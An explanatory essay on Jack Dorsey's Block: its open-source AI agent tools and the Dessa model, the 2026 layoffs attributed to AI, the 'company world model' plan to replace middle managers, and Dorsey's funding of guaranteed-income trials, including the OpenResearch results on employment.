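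Berd, a desktop app that Block made free and open source in August 2026, brings several coding agents into one window. According to the software company MindStudio, Berd has an Apache 2 licence, and users bring their own subscriptions or access keys for the agents. The project accepts bug reports but no code from outsiders, according to Gen.xyz's *AI agent desktop app Berd.xyz, from Jack Dorsey’s Block.xyz*. Anyone can make a separate version of Berd, but only Block decides what goes into the official one.

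These programs all depend on models developed outside Block. In March 2025 Block (2025) announced that it would use a new Nvidia computing system to research and train "open source generative AI models". Prasanna later told Sequoia that Block did not develop large language models itself, but was working on a speech-to-speech model "which we will open source".

Dessa, which Dorsey announced on 23 October 2026, appears to be that model. Its makers trained it entirely on recorded human conversation, without any text. EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported that Block has released it only to safety researchers and that the project page gives no date for a public release. The caution is sensible, but it means Block has not yet kept its promise.

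Block's summary of its AI work lists several open-source tools but no open-weight model. It also describes Moneybot, which answers Cash App customers' questions about their money, and Managerbot, which monitors sales and stock for shopkeepers. Block doesn't call either one open source or mention letting users choose the model. Programmers can modify goose, but Block's ordinary customers use whatever AI the company gives them.

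### How independent is a goose user?

The answer depends mostly on which model the user connects.

| Test | goose with a closed model | goose with an open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Yes for goose, no for the model | Yes for goose; the weights are available, but often not the training data |
| Change the model supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Run everything locally | No | Yes, if the tools are local too |
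| Train a comparable model | No | No, for almost everyone |

The freedom to change suppliers probably helps businesses most, because they can bargain better when they have an alternative. But a company that moves from Claude to GPT still depends on one of the few firms Dorsey complains about. Running an open-weight model locally gives stronger protection against that dependence, though the model is usually weaker.

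None of Block's tools makes it much easier to train a leading model. Prasanna hoped this would matter less over time, because large groups of small open models might outperform a single big one. He called this a research question, and wondered whether an infinite number of ants could build a spaceship. Block's engineers have since tried something similar in Buzz, but the company's post describes a setup its writer often uses, with "one frontier agent driving a swarm of cheaper, faster agents". That setup sends less work to the most expensive model but still requires one.

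An open-weight model such as Kimi K3 could take over the leading role if it were good enough. goose and Buzz make such a model more useful by giving it tools and a workspace, but users still have to get it from one of the few companies that train and publish open-weight models.

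## What does Dorsey expect AI to do to work, and what has Dorsey done about it?

In May 2020 Dorsey appeared on the podcast of Andrew Yang, who had just run for the Democratic presidential nomination on a promise to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. Dorsey said that people talked a lot about self-driving trucks, but that AI was "even coming for programming". He said one goal of machine learning was software that writes itself, so many entry-level programming jobs would "just not be as relevant anymore", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Jack Dorsey Tells Andrew Yang*. Dorsey backed Yang's remedy, a universal basic income (UBI) of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The Hill's *Jack Dorsey giving $5 million to Andrew Yang for COVID-19 relief ‘micro-grants’* (2020) reported that he described it as a floor for people to stand on while they learned new work.

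He had explained his reasons more fully in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published the month before. In a clip from the interview, AI Podcast's *Jack Dorsey*, he worried about cashiers, because Square, now Block, could see shoppers ordering and paying by phone or at kiosks. He predicted that people would not quit their jobs if they received payments of $1,000 a month, because the amount was too small, and that the money would free them to work out which skills they needed next. Researchers have since tested both predictions, partly with Dorsey's money.

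### Two rounds of cuts, two explanations

In March 2025, two months after Block released goose, Dorsey cut 931 jobs, about 8% of the company. He told staff by email that 460 of the cuts were for performance, 391 were for strategy, and 80 were management jobs removed to flatten the hierarchy. He denied that Block was "replacing folks with AI" or trying to hit a financial target, Payments Dive reported.

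On 26 February 2026, Dorsey gave AI as the reason for a much larger cut. He told shareholders in a letter, which Block (2026) published with its results, that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He also called 2025 a strong year. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes him as writing that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" and reports his view that a much smaller team using Block's tools could "do more and do it better". He said on X that the company was not in trouble. Banking Dive quotes his forecast that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion" and restructure in similar ways.

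Block offered departing staff six months of healthcare, $5,000 for personal expenses and severance that depended partly on length of service, according to the finance site Parameter. Terms could differ outside the United States.

The two explanations don't have to conflict. In *Jack Dorsey*, a spring 2026 interview with Sequoia, Dorsey said AI models had improved noticeably in December 2025. Before then they were good at prototypes and new projects, but now they could understand large, old codebases like Block's. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, described a longer process to Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. Eighteen months before the cuts would be late summer 2024, well before Dorsey's denial. Gradual progress can still eventually change a decision, but Ahuja's account makes December look less like a sudden break.

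After the Christmas holidays, Dorsey asked his executives whether they would build the same company if they were starting again with AI tools. They all said no. They then estimated the smallest number of people who could keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and meet Block's growth commitments while rebuilding the company around AI. They added a buffer for mistakes, and Dorsey admitted they made some. The process took less than three weeks. He did not mention testing the smaller headcount in part of Block first.

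Dorsey said he could have cut jobs gradually over months or years, but chose to act at once. He told Sequoia that losing 10% or 20% of the staff every year would be "soul-crushing". Block had already announced in November 2023 that it would cut around 8% of its workforce during 2024, and the March 2025 cuts followed.

### A company without middle managers

On 31 March 2026 Dorsey and Roelof Botha, the Sequoia investor on Block's board, published *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay on how the smaller company should work. Munis (2026) read it as predicting the "complete extinction" of middle management. Dorsey and Botha start from the observation that a leader can manage only about three to eight people well. Large organisations since the Roman army have therefore needed layers of managers to pass information up and down, and each layer slows it.

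Block's staff work remotely, so most of what they do leaves a record, such as a message, a piece of code or a recorded meeting. An AI system would read these records and keep an up-to-date account of what each team is building and what is holding it up. Dorsey and Botha call this a company world model. An engineer waiting on a change from the lending team, for example, would ask the system whether the change was finished. At an ordinary company, she might ask her manager, who would ask the lending team's manager.

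A second model, built from payments data, would cover customers. In one of their examples, the system predicts that a restaurant will run short of cash before a quiet season, arranges a short-term loan and offers it before the owner looks for one. No product manager has to plan this. If the system can't put together a solution because Block lacks some service, the company learns from the failure what to build next.

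Block would keep three kinds of job. Individual contributors build and run products and systems. "Directly responsible individuals" each take charge of a problem, such as certain shops leaving Square, and can draw people from several teams to solve it. Player-coaches help colleagues improve while still doing hands-on work. People would also still make ethical decisions and handle situations that are new to the system.

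Dorsey told Sequoia that Block had about five levels below him and that he wanted two or three by the end of 2026. If every manager had the same number of direct reports, organizing 6,000 people into five levels would require between five and six reports per manager, three levels about 18, and two levels 77. Dorsey said that ideally all 6,000 would report to him.

These numbers only make sense if passing on information takes up most of a manager's time. Managers also settle disputes, judge people's work and notice when someone is struggling. Dorsey and Botha assign some of this work to player-coaches, but a coach with 77 people could spend only about half an hour a week on each, even with no other work. Written records also leave things out. Employees may hesitate to write down doubts about the chief executive's plan when they know he can question the system that reads their messages. Dorsey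 and Botha acknowledge that parts of their plan will probably break before they work.

The plan is in tension with Dorsey's case against concentrated AI. In the 2020 interview with Fridman, he was scared by the question of who owns the data that AI uses, thought a few very large companies held far too much of it, and even thought regulation could help. But in the essay, Block's advantage over its rivals is its private record of both sides of millions of transactions. Employees could all question the company's model, but neither they nor the shopkeepers whose sales data went into it could choose a competing one.

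### Did AI replace the work?

Many observers suspected Block of "AI-washing", or presenting ordinary cost-cutting as a technological advance, and Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes deep cynicism about companies that do this. Block had grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to around 13,000 at its 2023 peak, so it had plenty of room to shrink. Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026) reports that its shares had also fallen 76% in five years, though Dorsey denied that financial performance was the reason for the layoffs.

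Some of what Dorsey told Sequoia supports the sceptics. He had given Square and Cash App separate chief executives and found that he was building something like a holding company, with different cultures and standards. "That was a mess," he said. The two businesses probably duplicated a good deal of work, and a company can merge duplicate teams without AI. Bloomberg noted in *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) that Block had been restructuring since 2024.

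But overhiring doesn't explain everything. Dorsey could have credited AI for the March 2025 cuts, when investors were already enthusiastic about it, but he denied that it was the reason. Block's engineers were also using AI agents heavily by the time of the second cut. Most likely, earlier overhiring left jobs that Block could do without, and better AI persuaded Dorsey to cut further than he otherwise would have. Nothing he has published shows how many of the 4,000 jobs were cut for each reason.

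Investors liked the AI explanation. Block's shares closed at $54.53 before the announcement and rose about 26%, to nearly $69, in after-hours trading. An executive sounds more far-sighted saying that AI has made 4,000 people unnecessary than admitting to having hired too many.

Profits can't settle the matter either. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Block's gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, up 24% from a year earlier. At that level of profit, cutting the staff from 10,000 to 6,000 would immediately raise gross profit per employee, a popular measure of efficiency, from $287,000 to $478,000, even if nobody worked any differently.

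Gross profit leaves out most office salaries, so the savings from cutting them show up in operating profit. If each departing employee had cost $200,000 a year, Block would save about $800 million a year once it had paid the severance. It would save the same amount whether AI had taken over their work, the remaining staff were working longer hours, or nobody was doing the work. Some of the damage from neglected work, such as ageing software or weak checks for fraud, might take years to appear. Sales could also keep growing because of products that the larger workforce had built.

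Block could provide better evidence by publishing how many faults its teams fixed, how long customers waited for help, and how often its services failed, before and after the cuts. Outsiders could then compare those figures with those of similar companies that adopted the same AI tools but kept their staff.

### Would most companies do the same?

Dorsey's forecast has until February 2027 to come true, but the economist Claudia Sahm rejected it within a week. In *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, Sahm (2026) argues that Block does not represent the tens of millions of American businesses, and that Dorsey had other options. Dorsey's essay with Botha partly supports her claim that Block is unrepresentative, because the approach it describes relies on a constant stream of payments data and a remote workforce that records nearly everything it does. A restaurant or a care home has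 neither, and most of its staff do physical work.

Counts of AI layoffs rely largely on the reasons employers give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, under 5%. Employers may exaggerate AI's part to impress investors or play it down to avoid anger, and the counts miss companies that stop hiring. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said there was "zero evidence" that AI was killing jobs and thought it was creating them. He was describing the whole economy, so he could be right even if job losses were severe at one company or among junior programmers, the group Dorsey had worried about in 2020.

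### Dorsey's money for guaranteed income

Dorsey announced a $5 million gift to Yang's non-profit, Humanity Forward, during their 2020 conversation. It came from #startsmall, the philanthropic fund that he had set up that April with $1 billion and whose grants he lists in a public spreadsheet. An unofficial copy, *#start small*, includes these grants for cash payments and related research or campaigning up to March 2021:

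| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2020 | Humanity Forward | $5 million | Cash for people hurt by the pandemic |
| 15 June 2020 | Reinvent Stockton Foundation | $3 million | Guaranteed income in Stockton, California |
| 22 July 2020 | Humanity Forward | $5 million | One-off and recurring payments |
| 29 July 2020 | Abundant Birth Project | $1.1 million | Monthly payments to 100 pregnant women in San Francisco |
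| 4 November 2020 | One Family Foundation | $5 million | Basic income and other help for poor cancer patients |
| 12 November 2020 | Reinvent Stockton Foundation | $15 million | City pilots run by Mayors for a Guaranteed Income |
| 12 November 2020 | OpenResearch | $15 million | Payments to people in a three-year trial |
| 12 January 2021 | Humanity Forward | $2 million | Campaign for cash relief in Congress |
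| 15 March 2021 | Cash Transfer Lab, New York University | $3.5 million | Research on policies such as UBI |
| 16 March 2021 | Community Foundation of San Joaquin | $1.25 million | Publicity for guaranteed income |

These grants total about $56 million. Dorsey added $3.5 million for San Francisco artists in May 2021 (SFist, 2021) and $1 million for a pilot in St. Louis in October 2023. The total is at least $60 million, nearly a tenth of the roughly $634 million that #startsmall had paid out by the end of 2023.

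The June 2020 grant appears to be the $3 million that Mayors for a Guaranteed Income (2020) dates to July. Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, had just founded the network. Dorsey said he gave the money to address inequality and called guaranteed income a tool to "close the wealth and income gap", according to CBS News' *Universal basic income cause gets a $3 million boost from Jack Dorsey*. Automation was only one of his motives, and he labelled most of the 2020 grants as pandemic relief.

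The mayors' programmes offered guaranteed income, meaning regular payments to a chosen group rather than to everyone. Pittsburgh planned to pay 200 residents $500 a month for two years, while Richmond, Virginia, began with 18 families. A programme that small can help those families, but it can't reliably measure an effect on employment.

### What $1,000 a month did

The OpenResearch trial was large enough to test Dorsey's predictions. OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory started by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups were probably due to the extra money.

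Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported the effects on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). Recipients of the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. They worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week, and their own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so they were still about $9,900 better off. Their partners also worked somewhat less.

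Dorsey's first prediction was therefore nearly right, since a few people stopped working but the great majority didn't. His second was less accurate, as Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs and no significant increase in education or training overall, though younger recipients may have studied more. People spent most of the time they gained on leisure, which they may well have valued, but this doesn't support the idea that a floor will lead people to retrain.

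In a companion paper on health, Sarah Miller and colleagues found that the money reduced stress and made it easier to afford food, but these benefits faded after the first year. They found no improvement in physical health.

An earlier pilot in Stockton looked more encouraging. During its first year, the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28% to 40%, compared with a rise from 32% to 37% in a comparison group. But only 125 people received the money, so a few people changing jobs could shift the result substantially.

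The Washington Times (2020) reported that Dorsey had told Yang the way to change policy was by "experimenting and showing case studies of why this works". He seems to have expected favourable results. To his credit, he also paid for a trial that could produce disappointing results, as it eventually did.

### From a trial to a permanent payment

Even a well-run trial can't show what a permanent UBI would do after AI had eliminated many jobs. The people in Texas and Illinois knew that their payments would end after three years, so quitting a good job was risky. A lifelong payment might lead more of them to quit, and might encourage some to start a long course of study that three years of payments wouldn't cover.

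The 1,000 recipients were also too few to affect the economy. If everyone received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents and employers might have to offer more for unpleasant jobs. Paying that to about 260 million American adults would also cost the government $3.1 trillion a year before any savings on other benefits. Everything #startsmall had given away by the end of 2023, for all causes, would cover less than two hours of those payments.

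Mass unemployment would change what the results mean. The trial took place while employers were mostly short of workers, so people who worked less were usually giving up hours they could have had. If there were far more workers than jobs, one person's decision to work less might leave an opening for someone else. Even if people had money to live on while they retrained, retraining would help only if employers wanted the new skills. A payment of $12,000 a year would replace only 8% of the pay of a programmer who had earned $150,000. It could keep people fed and housed, as Dorsey intended, but many would still lose their current homes or have to move.

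Dorsey and Botha don't mention UBI in their essay, and Dorsey didn't bring it up in the Sequoia interview, where he discussed the layoffs at length. He said that cutting early had let Block treat the people it laid off more generously. That helps only Block's former employees. If most companies followed Block, many of the people they laid off would need the kind of guaranteed public income that Dorsey argued for in 2020.
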